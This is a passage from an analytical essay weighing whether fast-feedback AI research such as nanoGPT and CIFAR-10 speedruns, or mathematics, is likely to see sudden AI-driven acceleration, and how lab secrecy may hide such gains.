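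Much of AI research has a measurable goal, such as lower loss, shorter training runs or cheaper answers, and labs can try many ideas on small models within minutes. If quick feedback is what lets AI improve suddenly, this part of AI research should be the next to see a sudden gain.

METR's optimisation records are the most direct test of that reply, and so far they are evidence against it. The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests are small pieces of AI research with a precise score, and a CIFAR-10 training run takes about two seconds. AI has set records in both without clearly speeding up progress in either, perhaps partly because each record uses up an easy idea. Contestants and earlier researchers had already cut the training time for a nanoGPT-type model about 700-fold since 2019, so the remaining gains are harder to find. An open problem in mathematics, by contrast, doesn't get harder as people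 work on it, and their partial results may make it easier.

Secrecy and restrictions could also hide an acceleration. Labs have reasons to keep efficiency gains secret, and Anthropic limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 could help develop frontier language models. Outsiders who used it for speedruns may therefore have had a weaker research assistant than Anthropic's own staff. This makes the public record better evidence of what outsiders can do than of what the labs can do.

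Mathematics gives the best reason to think a jump could reach beyond engineering. Choosing an approach to a problem that has defeated people for generations takes something like research judgement, which labs don't know how to train directly. Claude seems to have made such choices itself in its earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis. But Riemann had posed the question in 1859, everyone agreed that it mattered, and a computer can check whether a proof is complete. It would also take research judgement to turn an open-ended question in AI research into a problem with a trustworthy score, which somebody would have to do before the same approach could be used.
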